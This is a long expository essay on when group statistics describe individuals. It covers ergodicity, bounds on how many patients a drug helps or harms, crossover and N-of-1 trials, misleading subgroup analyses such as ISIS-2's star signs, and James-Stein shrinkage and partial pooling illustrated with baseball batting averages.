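Covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, and it has the same sign as the correlation. For the typists, the between-person part of the covariance is −40 and the within-person part is about +6.7, for a total of −33.3. A survey that tests each person once can measure only the total. Each part can be positive, negative or zero, and *What ergodicity means for you* uses simulations to show that the two can vary independently.

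### When group results carry over to individuals

In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar borrowed a concept from physics to state when results from a group also describe its members. *When Average Isn't Good Enough* credits him as apparently the first to make the connection. Physicists call a process ergodic if following one system for a long time gives the same averages as looking at many such systems at one moment. In psychology this requires two conditions:

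- **Homogeneity:** the same statistical model describes every person.
- **Stationarity:** the model's properties, such as the mean and the spread, don't change over time.

These requirements are very strong. Suppose each person's mood varies around their own average with a standard deviation of 10 points, and those averages also have a standard deviation of 10 across people. Moods surveyed on a single day would then have a standard deviation of about 14 points (√200), compared with 10 for any one person over time. A lasting difference in people's usual mood is therefore enough to violate homogeneity. Learning, ageing or recovering from an illness violates stationarity.

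Quetelet's claim about the Scottish soldiers was of this kind, because he thought measuring thousands of men once was like measuring one man thousands of times.

Many psychologists nevertheless interpret differences between people as if they described what happens within a person. Speelman, Parker and colleagues reached that conclusion in *Most Psychological Researchers Assume Their Samples Are Ergodic* after reviewing a year of articles in three major journals.

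### Six samples measured day after day

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, tested how much group and individual results can differ. They used six existing studies, each of which had measured its participants dozens or hundreds of times. In the first, 43 people with anxiety or depression and 35 healthy people rated their feelings four times a day for 30 days. The others included people with personality disorders, two groups of patients about to start treatment, and 535 Dutch volunteers who kept diaries.

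You can picture each study as a grid with one column per person and one row per occasion. A correlation calculated down a column shows how two things vary together in one person, while one calculated along a row shows how they do so across people on one occasion. Fisher and his colleagues calculated many correlations of each kind and compared the averages.

| People | Quantities compared | Across people | Within a person | Spread of the within-person correlations (SD) |
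|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 78 | Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 78 | Fear and avoidance | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 69 | Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.39 | −0.35 | 0.22 |
| 83 | Positive and negative mood | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 63 | Positive and negative mood | −0.26 | −0.33 | 0.28 |
| 64 | Positive and negative mood | −0.50 | −0.58 | 0.21 |
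| 535 | Positive and negative mood, calmer feelings | −0.66 | −0.46 | 0.21 |
| 535 | Positive and negative mood, more excited feelings | −0.43 | −0.39 | 0.22 |

Five of the nine averages are within 0.08 of each other. But the heart-rate averages moved apart when the researchers removed the influence of each measurement on the next, leaving four that agreed. The largest gaps are in the first sample, probably because it mixed patients with healthy people. Patients tend to score high on both depression and worry, and healthy people low on both, which raises the correlation across people even if the two feelings rarely rise and fall together in any one person.

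The average also hides large differences between individuals. For depressed mood and worry, the correlations ranged from −0.11 in one person to 0.89 in another. Some people showed no relation between fear and avoidance. Fisher and colleagues suggested testing whether those people fail to respond to exposure therapy, which reduces fear by getting patients to stop avoiding what they fear. A test is needed because a correlation in someone's daily ratings doesn't show what would happen if the person stopped avoiding things.

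They reported that correlations varied two to four times as much between individuals as between groups. This headline result is weaker than it sounds, because each "group" was the same set of people on a different occasion. The smaller figure therefore shows how much a summary of the whole group changed from one occasion to the next, and we should expect individuals to vary more than that.

A typical person's ratings of depressed mood varied by 22 points on a 100-point scale, while the group average varied by only 2.8. By the square-root rule, the mean of 78 people who each vary independently by 22 points should vary by 22/√78, or 2.5 points, so the gap is mostly an ordinary effect of averaging. The stronger evidence is that individuals' correlations differed by far more than chance would explain. With about 130 ratings per person, chance alone would give the correlations between depressed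 mood and worry a spread of less than 0.1, but the actual spread was 0.22.

### Is ergodicity necessary?

Fisher and his colleagues wrote that group results carry over to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, replied that this condition is too strict, because a group result may still hold for individuals once researchers account for how people differ or change. They call this conditional equivalence.

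The two typists fit that argument. They differ in their usual speed and accuracy, so the data are not ergodic. But if you subtract each typist's own averages, both have the same three results: one error fewer than usual at 10 words a minute below their usual speed, the usual number at their usual speed, and one more at 10 words a minute above it. The pooled correlation is then +1, which is correct for both typists.

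Subtracting averages requires several measurements per person, but a randomised experiment needs only one. If a coin toss decides whether each of a thousand typists works 10 words a minute faster or slower than usual, good and bad typists will be about equally common in both groups. If they all respond like these two, the hurried group will make about two more errors per thousand words. Adolf and Fried note that drug trials use the same principle. The result is an average effect, and individual responses may differ from it.

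Adolf and Fried are right about the logic, and the example of the typists is enough to prove it. How much this helps in practice depends on whether researchers know which differences to allow for. Subtracting each person's average would not have made the correlations between mood and worry similar across people, because they were already calculated within each person and still ranged from slightly negative to strongly positive.

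A process can fail to be ergodic in one respect and still have the same relation between people as within a person. So even if psychological processes are never ergodic, as *Statistics is not measurement* (2025) argues, its conclusion that differences between people are uninformative about changes within a person doesn't follow. In Fisher's data, the average correlations between positive and negative mood were often close at the two levels, but nobody could have known which ones would be close without measuring people repeatedly.

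### A test on 4,000 brains

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare people's brain scans to learn how a brain carries out a task. Many of the field's theories are about processes within individuals, but much of its research relies on group averages and differences between people, as Mattoni, Fisher and colleagues (2025) note in their review, *Group-to-individual generalizability and individual-level inferences in cognitive neuroscience*.

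*Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two levels in more than 4,000 children, to find out how brain activity relates to the time a child needs to cancel a response. Each child lay in a scanner and pressed a button to show which way an arrow pointed, but had to hold back on the one trial in six that included a stop signal.

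Children who stopped faster on average had more activity in many brain areas, but within the same child, activity in several of these areas was higher on trials when stopping was slower. In five of the 14 brain networks examined, the relation between stopping time and activity was clearly negative across children and clearly positive within them.

Nobody can observe stopping time on a single trial, because a child who stops successfully doesn't press anything. The researchers estimated it with a statistical model, so the reversal depends partly on that model. They also measured directly how quickly children pressed the button on ordinary trials, and again found several areas where the relation had opposite signs at the two levels.

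The within-child results were also averages over thousands of children. In a network that helps detect important signals, the mean effect was only about 0.15 times the standard deviation across children. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 44% of the children would have an estimate with the opposite sign to the mean, though noise would account for some of these.

Some of the variation was systematic. The model divided the children into 1,936 who expected a stop signal more the longer they had gone without one, and 2,487 who expected it less. In half the networks, slower stopping went with more activity in one group and less in the other.

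## What a percentage leaves open about each case

Suppose 100 people take a tablet for a headache, and two hours later 50 of them are free of pain. Each person may have had a 50% chance of relief, or the group may be a mixture of 50 people who always get relief and 50 who never do. As with the rats that learned to press a lever, testing each person once can't show which explanation is right, however many people take part. Bernard, who thought it ridiculous to report nerve roots as sensitive 25 times in 100, assumed that every such rate came from a mixture.

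### What a second trial adds

The difference appears when the same people treat a second headache. If everyone has an even chance each time, about 25 people get relief both times, 50 once and 25 neither time. In the mixture, 50 get relief both times, 50 never do, and nobody gets it just once.

Let *p* be one person's chance of success, *m* the mean of these chances across the group, and *v* their variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If a person's two trials are independent, the chance of succeeding in both is *p*², so the share of the group that succeeds twice is the mean of *p*². The variance is the mean of (*p* − *m*)², which works out as the mean of *p*² minus *m*². Therefore

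share succeeding twice = *m*² + *v*.

When everyone has a chance of 0.5, *v* is zero and the share is 25%. In the mixture, every chance is either 0 or 1, which is 0.5 away from the mean, so *v* is 0.25 and the share is 50%. If people's chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, *v* is 1/12 and the share is 33%.

Two trials per person measure how much the chances vary, but not whether people fall into distinct kinds. If half the people in a group have a 21% chance of success and half have a 79% chance, about 33% would be expected to succeed both times, as in the group whose chances range evenly. Telling the two groups apart takes four trials per person, and even then the results are close. About 17% of the two-kind group succeed exactly twice, compared with 20% of the other.

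The formula also assumes that nothing links the two trials except the person's own chance. If both headaches come in the same bad week, the results will agree more often than that chance alone would produce, and a group of similar people will look like a mixture of different ones.

### How many patients a drug helps or harms

A comparison between a drug and no treatment leaves even more open, because the two rates come from different patients. Suppose that in a large randomised trial 50% of patients recover without the drug and 60% recover with it. The average treatment effect, which is the mean difference a treatment makes across a group, is 10 percentage points. The drug may have helped more than 10 patients in every 100 if it also prevented others from recovering.

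Assume that each patient would either recover or not recover with the drug, and likewise without it. Some patients recover either way (*a*), some recover only with the drug (*b*, the helped), some recover only without it (*h*, the harmed), and the rest don't recover either way. In percentages, the trial establishes that

*a* + *h* = 50 and *a* + *b* = 60.

Subtracting one from the other gives *b* − *h* = 10. The helped outnumber the harmed by 10, but the trial doesn't determine either number. The share who don't recover either way is 100 − *a* − *b* − *h*, or 40 − *h*. That share can't be negative, so *h* can be anything from 0 to 40, and *b* anything from 10 to 50.

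| Share of patients | Fewest harmed | Outcomes unrelated | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Helped | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Harmed | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Recover neither way | 40% | 20% | 0% |

*Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) gives the general rule. If the two recovery rates are *p* and *q*, the share who recover either way is at least *p* + *q* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *p* and *q*. The other three shares follow from this share and the two rates.

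A bigger or better randomised trial cannot narrow these limits, as Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*. Randomisation makes the two groups comparable, but it doesn't show how a patient's outcome in one group relates to the outcome the same patient would have had in the other. More patients would only make the 50% and the 60% more precise.

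Knowing the patients' conditions does help. Suppose half the patients have a mild form of the disease and half a severe form. The drug raises the recovery rate from 90% to 100% in the mild form and from 10% to 20% in the severe form. The overall rates are still 50% and 60%. But the drug can't have harmed anyone with the mild form, since they all recovered with it, and it can have harmed at most 10% of those with the severe form. The maximum share of all patients it can have harmed therefore falls from 40% to 5%. Bernard would have approved of separating the patients this way, although the form of the disease here predicts only who recovers, not how well the drug works.

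Another way to narrow the limits is to assume a range for the correlation between a patient's two outcomes, as Wu and colleagues do. If the correlation is not negative, the drug harms at most 20% of patients in the example. They consider this assumption mild because a patient's general health affects both outcomes. It is usually plausible, but a drug that cures one form of a disease and aggravates another could violate it. If the correlation is at most 0.5, the drug must harm at least 8% of patients, even though it raises the recovery rate.

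Wu and colleagues also imagine a drug that saves 80% of one group and kills the other 20%, who would have lived without it. In a second group, it saves 60% and makes no difference to the rest. The drug raises survival by an average of 60 percentage points in both groups, but Wu and colleagues think doctors should hesitate to give it to the first. A patient who can't tell how the drug will affect them gains the same 60 points in their chance of survival in either group. But there is more reason in the first group to look for the condition that determines whom the drug kills, because a doctor who knew it could save everyone by withholding the drug from those patients.

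The statistician Stephen Senn (2018) does the same exercise in *Personal perils* with a real trial, which compared two drugs for an inflamed gullet in more than 3,000 patients. After eight weeks, esomeprazole had healed 92.1% of its patients and pantoprazole 87.3%. Perhaps esomeprazole would heal everyone whom pantoprazole heals, plus another 4.8% of patients, so all patients should get it unless it costs more or has worse side effects. Or perhaps 12.7% of patients heal only with esomeprazole and 7.9% only with pantoprazole. Then one drug or the other would heal every patient, and a test that matched patients to drugs would be extremely valuable.

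Doctors often summarise such a result as the number needed to treat, which is 1 divided by the difference between the rates. Here it is 1/0.048, or about 21, so on average one more patient heals for every 21 who take esomeprazole instead of pantoprazole. Several trials combined gave a figure of 25 for the same drug, which a 2015 commentary in *Nature* took to mean that it helps only one patient in 25. Senn objects that the number needed to treat is the same whether 4.8% or 12.7% of patients do better on esomeprazole.

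The count of patients helped also depends on the cutoff researchers choose. In trials of paracetamol for tension headaches, 59% of people had no more than mild pain after two hours, compared with 49% on placebo. A review concluded that only 10% of people benefited. Senn (2016), in *Painful dichotomies*, replied that the figures would be the same if paracetamol shortened every headache by a quarter. In a simple model of how headaches end, the average duration would fall by about 45 minutes, from 2.97 to 2.24 hours. Everyone would have benefited, but the 10% would include only the headaches shortened to under two hours, which would otherwise have lasted between 2 hours and about 2 hours 40 minutes.

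### Treating the same patient more than once

A patient either takes the drug for a given illness or doesn't, so we can't observe both outcomes. If the illness comes back, a patient in a crossover trial can get the drug one time and a placebo another. But if a headache goes away with paracetamol in March and another persists with placebo in April, the April headache may simply have been worse.

Senn suggests repeating the comparison by treating four headaches per patient in two pairs, with paracetamol for one headache in each pair and placebo for the other, in random order. This gives two differences between drug and placebo for every patient. If the drug works better for some people, those with a large difference in one pair will tend to have a large difference in the other. If the differences come only from good and bad days, the difference in one pair won't predict the difference in the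 other. The covariance of the two differences across patients estimates the variance of the drug's true effects, for the same reason that double successes reveal the variance of people's chances.

An N-of-1 trial repeatedly compares treatments in one patient. If the difference between drug and placebo varies by 10 points from one pair to the next, then by the square-root rule it takes 25 pairs to reduce the typical error of that patient's mean difference to 2 points. A patient with a daily symptom could complete 25 pairs, but someone with a monthly headache would need about four years. A set of shorter trials can still show how much patients differ, as Araujo, Julious and Senn explain in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (2016).

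*The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* applies the idea to blood pressure. Each patient takes all four of the usual first-choice drugs, one at a time, and then repeats two of them. Neither patients nor doctors know which drug is in use. The repeats help show whether a patient's blood pressure was lowest on one drug because of the drug itself or because the patient took it in a favourable season.

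*Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (Senn, 2018) reports a trial in which 71 patients each took two doses of the same drug. The table shows how many met the trial's standard for a response.

| | Responded to lower dose | Did not respond to lower dose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responded to higher dose | 20 | 14 | 34 |
| Did not respond to higher dose | 8 | 29 | 37 |
| Total | 28 | 43 | 71 |

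Of the 28 patients who responded to the lower dose, only 20 also responded to the higher one. The other eight are hard to explain if response is a fixed trait, since a drug that works at a low dose should normally work at a higher one. Senn concludes that response most likely varies from one occasion to the next.

But the table is also evidence of lasting differences between patients. If the two results had been unrelated, about 13 patients (34 × 28/71) would have responded to both doses. Chance would produce 20 or more such patients well under one time in a hundred. So the truth is somewhere between the even chance and the fixed mixture. The differences needn't come from the drug, because some patients might have improved both times without it. To find out, the trial would also need repeated placebo periods.

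Suppose 1,000 people have headaches that reliably last at least five hours if untreated. Each person takes a drug for one headache, and 700 are free of pain within two hours. The drug might work every time for 70% of people, or 70% of the time for everyone. If they all treated a second headache, 700 people would get relief both times in the first case, but only about 490 would in the second. Senn thinks researchers often don't check which explanation is right before looking for a gene that explains why some patients respond. That search would make sense only if the number of people who got relief both times was well above 490.

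The way a trial selects patients can also make them appear to respond to a drug. Someone whose blood pressure averages 125/85 might enter the trial on a day when it is above 130/90, then measure 120/80 on a later day. A doctor who compares the two readings would call this patient a responder, even if the drug did nothing.

Senn's argument is strong against anyone who claims to have identified responders by measuring each person once, but it doesn't show that people respond alike. In a 2014 talk, *Mastering variation*, he said of personal response that "the truth is that nobody knows", which includes those who think it is small. He exempts from his criticism trials that define a subgroup in advance by a known biological difference, such as a mutation in a tumour.

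Repeated crossovers could often settle the matter, but they are rare. They are slow and expensive, and they work only if one treatment's effects have worn off before the next begins. *Response heterogeneity* gives psychological therapy as an example where that assumption may be unreasonable, since patients may keep what they have learned.

### Comparing the spread of outcomes

Ordinary trials can provide indirect evidence. Take the imaginary drug from earlier that lowers blood pressure by 10 points in half of the patients and raises it by 10 in the other half. The mean doesn't change, but the readings spread out. If their standard deviation is 10 points without the drug, it will be about 14 (√200) with the drug, provided the drug's effect is unrelated to the patient's untreated reading. A drug that lowers everyone's blood pressure by the same amount leaves the spread unchanged.

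In *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults*, Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for 222 trials with 61,144 patients. They divided the standard deviation under the drug by that under placebo. The ratio was 0.98 for symptom scores at the end of the trials (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.00) and 1.00 for changes in score (0.99 to 1.02). They concluded that it may be most reasonable to assume that the average effect applies to each patient.

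The average effect was about 2 points on a 52-point scale. Many psychiatrists believe that this small average combines large benefits for some patients with little or none for others. Suppose 20% of patients gain 10 points and the rest gain nothing. The mean gain is 2 points, and the standard deviation of the gains is 4. If scores under placebo have a standard deviation of 8 points, and the gains are unrelated to how patients would do on placebo, the ratio of the standard deviation under treatment to that under placebo would be √(1 + 16/64), or 1.12. The trials are therefore strong evidence against this version of the psychiatrists' view.

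They aren't evidence against smaller differences. Under the same assumptions, a ratio of 1.02 would allow a standard deviation of 1.6 points in the gains. If the gains followed a bell curve around 2, about one patient in ten would gain more than 4 points and one in ten would do worse than on placebo. The comparison is insensitive because even sizeable differences between patients in a drug's effect add little to the much larger variation in how patients with depression would fare anyway.

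The assumption that gains are unrelated to placebo outcomes is the main point of dispute. A patient's improvement on the drug is their improvement on placebo plus the drug's own effect. Write σ_P for the standard deviation of improvement on placebo, σ_E for that of the drug's effect, and ρ for the correlation between them. The variance under the drug is then

σ_P² + σ_E² + 2ρσ_Pσ_E.

If ρ is negative, the last term can cancel the extra variation. Munkholm and colleagues acknowledged this but thought an exact cancellation unlikely. McCutcheon, Pillinger and colleagues (2022), in *Reappraising the variability of effects of antipsychotic medication in schizophrenia*, expected a negative correlation, because patients who improve a lot on placebo have few symptoms left for a drug to relieve.

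They estimated the correlation in three ways and got −0.32, −0.39 and −0.62. Using −0.32, the most cautious figure, they reanalysed 66 trials of antipsychotic drugs with 17,202 patients. The mean benefit was 8.6 points on a standard symptom scale, with an estimated standard deviation across patients of 13.5. On those figures, a quarter of patients gain at least 17.7 points, while another quarter do at least half a point worse than on placebo.

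So effects can differ greatly between patients even in trials with similar spreads. But McCutcheon and colleagues' estimate of how much they differ is shaky. The figure of −0.62 came from patients who switched from placebo to the drug. The researchers counted the change before the switch as the placebo response and the change afterwards as the drug's effect. A patient who had a bad day at the switch would seem to respond little to placebo and a lot to the drug, so random fluctuation alone creates a negative correlation. The figure of −0.32 came from a single trial, where the researchers used age, sex and initial severity to predict how much 88 placebo patients would have benefited from the drug. If the true correlation were −0.1 and the spreads were equal, the estimated variation in effects would be less than a third as large.

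Even if everyone agreed on the correlation, the same trials could fit either large or fairly small differences between patients. Setting the variance under the drug equal to its observed value gives a quadratic equation for σ_E, which has two positive solutions when the spread is smaller under the drug and ρ is negative. For example, if the ratio is 0.97, σ_P is 20 points and ρ is −0.32, then σ_E can be either 10.6 or 2.2 points. The formula that McCutcheon and colleagues used always gives the larger solution.

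Patients' outcomes can vary even when a treatment has the same effect on everyone. In *Understanding variability*, Howes and Chapman (2024) rightly warn that equal spreads can hide differences that cancel out, and that trials which exclude hard-to-treat patients may show too little variation. But they also imagine two antidepressants that each beat placebo by 2 points on average, and calculate that the share of patients who gain at least 8 points over placebo is 7% in a trial where scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, and 27% where it is 10. This doesn't follow, because the scores could vary just as much without the drugs, and each drug could give every patient exactly 2 points.

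### Dividing cases until a difference turns up

Researchers convinced that some condition must explain who responds can settle on one that doesn't matter. Cournot explained in 1843 how this happens, using the share of births that are boys. A statistician can divide births by the parents' marital status, age, religion and occupation, by whether they live in a town, by season, and so on without limit. The more divisions there are, the more likely it is that at least one will show a large difference in the share of boys by chance.

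The same thing could have happened with Bernard's dogs if he had tried enough irrelevant conditions. A difference that chance would produce in only one division out of 1,000 is good evidence if the statistician chose that division beforehand, but not if it turned up after 1,000 tries. Readers can't tell which of these happened from the published result alone, because, as Cournot put it, "unsuccessful tests usually leave no traces". They also need to know how many divisions the statistician tried.

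Cournot compared two ways of dividing births by date. If the share of boys differed between the half-year after the summer solstice and the other half, he would be inclined to think the difference was real, because diet, work and temperature change with the seasons and might affect conception. If it differed by as much between even and odd days of the month, he would attribute the difference to chance. Nothing in nature or social life follows even and odd days, so a statistician would probably have tried this division only after many others.

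Cournot admitted that nobody can measure exactly how plausible a division of the births was beforehand. Most people would expect Paris to differ from the rest of France, but they might disagree about Corsica. New data can settle such disagreements. If the difference between even and odd days persisted in a new set of births, he wrote, we would have to accept it, however bizarre it seemed. The new births test only one division, so the statistician no longer has hundreds of chances to be misled.

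*Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, by the Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group, describes an imaginary trial in which 40 of 1,000 treated patients die, compared with 60 of 1,000 untreated ones. Among patients with even birth dates, 18 treated and 22 untreated patients die, which looks like almost no benefit. Among those with odd birth dates, the numbers are 22 and 38, so the treatment seems to cut deaths by nearly half. Chance would produce a contrast at least this large about one time in eight. Testing each half separately hides this, because the result is statistically significant in only one half. Researchers should instead test whether the two effects differ.

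The best-known real example is ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in about 17,000 patients with a suspected heart attack. After a month, 804 of those who took aspirin had died, compared with 1,016 of those who took placebo. The *Lancet* wanted a table of results for different kinds of patient. According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the researchers agreed on condition that the first line compared patients by star sign. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) gives the numbers.

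| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

In the trial, aspirin seemed useless for Libras and Geminis but seemed to halve the death rate for Capricorns. The researchers had picked out Libra and Gemini because they were the least promising of the 12 signs. Even if aspirin worked equally well for everybody, at least one sign would more likely than not show no benefit. Each sign had about 700 patients in each half of the trial, so the expected deaths per sign would be roughly 67 with aspirin and 85 with placebo, and chance can easily erase that difference.

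In ISIS-1, an earlier trial of the heart drug atenolol, Leos seemed to benefit most. Their deaths in the first day or so fell by 71%, compared with an average of 24% for the other star signs. When the researchers counted deaths over the first week instead, only Scorpios showed a statistically significant benefit.

Few doctors are misled by trial results divided by star sign, but results divided by sex are harder to dismiss. A 1978 trial suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had recently had a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. Only 179 of its 585 patients were women. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* recounts that the US Food and Drug Administration approved aspirin for this use in men only and did not extend the approval to women until 1998.

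Peto recommends naming one subgroup before the trial and predicting which way the difference will go. Otherwise he would usually trust the proportional benefit in the whole trial more than the result in any subgroup. Doctors can still treat patients differently, because the same proportional benefit saves more lives among those at higher risk. If aspirin cuts deaths by about a fifth, it saves about 4 in 100 patients whose risk of dying is 20%, but only about 4 in 1,000 of those whose risk is 2%. Tests for differences between subgroups also often miss real ones, so Peto's caution can mean overlooking a difference that matters.

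A new trial is the best check on a subgroup result, and it sometimes confirms the result. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* describes how pooled data suggested that alteplase, a drug that dissolves clots, still works when given 3 to 4.5 hours after a stroke, and a further trial confirmed this. Pooled data also suggested that glyceryl trinitrate helps within six hours, but a later trial that treated patients before they reached hospital did not find a benefit. Researchers ran a follow-up trial of a third drug, piracetam, but never published the result.

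## When the average is the better guide

A doctor who ignored the star signs in ISIS-2 and went by the average result would have given aspirin to Libras and Geminis, and would almost certainly have been right. The average can also be the better guide when cases really differ, either because the decision depends only on a total or because nobody knows enough about the individual case to do better than start from the group.

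### Decisions about totals

An insurer covers 10,000 people for £100,000 each, and on average 1% of such people die within a year. The insurer should expect about 100 deaths and £10 million in claims. If the deaths are independent, their number has a standard deviation of about 10, so claims above £13 million are very unlikely. The insurer doesn't need to know who will die or whether everyone has the same risk. If 100 customers were certain to die that year and the rest were certain to survive, the claims would be exactly £10 million.

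Some averages matter in themselves, as Cournot noted of a country's grain harvest or the yield of a tax, and so do many figures in public health. In a hypothetical city of a million people, 10,000 have a 10% chance of a heart attack in the next few years and the rest have a 0.5% chance. One programme would halve the risk of the first group and prevent 500 heart attacks. Another would cut everybody's risk by a tenth and prevent about 595. If the programmes cost the same and the aim is to prevent as many heart attacks as possible, officials should choose the second, even though most people's risk would fall only from 0.5% to 0.45% and nobody would know whose heart attack it had prevented.

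But a mean is safe to plan with only if the cases are largely independent. If the insurer covers 10,000 houses on one flood plain, and a flood destroys them all once in a hundred years, the average loss is still £10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and £1 billion in the year of the flood. Cournot called this kind of dependence "solidarity". Rain today and rain tomorrow in the same place share many causes, while two crimes usually have little to do with each other. He thought this was why crime figures vary less from year to year than the weather does.

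The mean also has to come from the right group. Suppose a life insurance policy pays £100,000, and half the customers have a 0.5% risk of dying during its term while the other half have a 1.5% risk. A premium of £1,000 covers the average claim. But a competitor who can identify the low-risk customers could offer them a premium of £600. If they switched, the first insurer would be left with customers who average £1,500 each in claims. So even someone who cares only about totals may have to look for the conditions that produce them.

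Cournot's other kind of mean is useful only as a signal. He suggested watching the mean height of conscripts, because a change in the nation's health would show up in it, and one number is easier to follow than many complicated facts. But such a mean can also change because the mix of cases has changed, as Cournot showed with the conviction rate. After a hard winter, when firewood is expensive, more people end up in court for cutting timber illegally. If courts convict 80% of timber defendants and 50% of all others, and the timber defendants' share rises from 10% to 30%, the overall conviction rate rises from 53% to 59% even though the courts are no stricter. You have to look at each type of crime separately to see this.

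### Eighteen baseball players

Averages can also improve estimates of individuals. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, used the first 45 turns at bat of each of 18 baseball players in the 1970 season to predict his batting average for the rest of the season. A player's batting average is the share of his turns in which he gets a hit.

The obvious prediction is the player's own average so far. Efron and Morris instead moved each player most of the way towards the group mean of .265, keeping only about 21% of his distance from it. These are eight of the 18 players:

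| Player | First 45 turns | Prediction | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Howard | .356 | .281 | .276 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Santo | .244 | .259 | .269 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

The adjusted predictions were closer for 15 of the 18 players. Their typical error was about .035, compared with .065 for the players' own early averages. Ignoring the individual records and predicting .265 for everybody would have given a typical error of only about .037.

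The early records were such poor predictors because they were mostly luck. If all 18 players had been equally good, chance would still have given their averages over 45 turns a standard deviation of about .066. The actual standard deviation was .070. A player at the top of such a list is probably both good and lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to the rest of the season.

The method comes from a theorem that Charles Stein discovered in the 1950s and developed with Willard James in 1961. If *x* is a player's early average, *m* the group mean and *k* the number of players, the prediction is

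*m* + *w*(*x* − *m*), where *w* = 1 − (*k* − 3)σ²/*V*.

Here σ is the standard deviation due to chance, and *V* is the sum of the squared distances of the early averages from *m*. With 18 players, σ² = 0.0043 and *V* = 0.083, *w* is about 0.2. (Efron and Morris first rescaled the averages so that chance affected them all equally, which gave 0.209.)

James and Stein proved that moving the measurements towards a fixed guess in this way lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true values are, provided there are at least three quantities and the errors are independent, bell-shaped and of the same known size. (With a fixed guess, the constant is *k* − 2. Using the group's own mean as the guess requires at least four quantities.) The method works because errors add to the spread. On average, a measurement's squared distance from the guess exceeds the true value's by σ², so the measurements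 as a whole lie too far from it. With enough measurements, you can estimate the excess and correct for it. If the guess is bad, *V* is large, *w* is close to 1 and the measurements hardly move.

The theorem guarantees a smaller total error, but the error for an individual player can increase. The prediction for Roberto Clemente got slightly worse. Efron and Morris had included him because they knew from other seasons that he was an exceptional hitter. In a group of 18, the expected squared error for one very unusual member can be up to 4.6 times as large as it would be using that member's own record.

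Efron and Morris therefore also tried limiting how far a prediction could move from the player's own average. With a fairly strict limit, Clemente's prediction was .351, almost exactly right. But Thurman Munson's fell from .244 to .218, and he went on to hit .316. Both men had extreme early records, and it took information beyond those 45 turns at bat, such as Clemente's earlier seasons, to tell whose record was closer to his true ability.

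### How much weight the group deserves

The general method is partial pooling, which means estimating each case from its own data and the group's data together. Let *A* be the variance of the real differences between cases, and *D* the variance of the error in one case's own record. The weight on that record is then

*A*/(*A* + *D*),

and the rest goes to the group mean. If the cases are all alike, *A* is zero and everyone gets the group mean. If they differ enormously, each case keeps nearly its own figure. More data about a case makes *D* smaller, so the case's own record counts for more. On Efron and Morris's estimate of how much the players differed, a player's own average would deserve as much weight as the group's after about 170 turns at bat.

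In practice, you have to estimate *A* from the same data. The documentation of Stan, a program for fitting statistical models, describes this as estimating how similar the cases are. Partial pooling therefore doesn't assume that individuals are alike.

Efron and Morris applied the method to toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. One city had 29% more infections than expected from the ages of its inhabitants, the highest figure, but its standard error was 30 percentage points. Another had 21% more, with a standard error of only 4 points. The real differences between cities had a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the method gave the first city's own figure a weight of about 12% and the second's about 90%. This reduced the estimates to 3.5% and 19%, and the first city dropped to twelfth place. The cities with the highest and lowest raw figures were also the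 two with the largest standard errors. Officials who sent help to the city with the highest raw figure would have been responding mainly to noise.

The same reasoning applies to Bernard's surgeon. If surgeons lose 10% of their patients on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, then a surgeon who has lost two of his first five patients has an estimated death rate of about 14%, rather than the 40% in his own record. After several hundred operations, his own record would determine most of the estimate.

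Partial pooling can still mislead if the group mixes distinct kinds of cases. With Bernard's dogs, you would have to pool the rested and the exhausted ones separately, which requires knowing that rest matters.

### Rules against experts

In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to statistical prediction on grounds similar to Bernard's. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one does not have an 80% chance of reoffending. In his view, each delinquent is certain to reoffend or certain not to, and someone who knew all the causes could say which.

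Someone who doesn't know the causes still has to predict something. One common way to score a forecast is to take its squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a share *q* of a group reoffends and everyone in it gets the same forecast *p*, the mean penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

If everyone gets the same forecast, the average squared error is smallest when that forecast equals the group's rate. For Allport's delinquents, forecasting an 80% chance of reoffending for everybody gives an error of 0.16, while forecasting 100% gives 0.20. An expert who gives half of them 70% and half 90%, on a hunch unrelated to what they will do, has an error of 0.17. So even if Allport was right about causes, individual forecasts beat the group's rate only when they reflect real differences between people.

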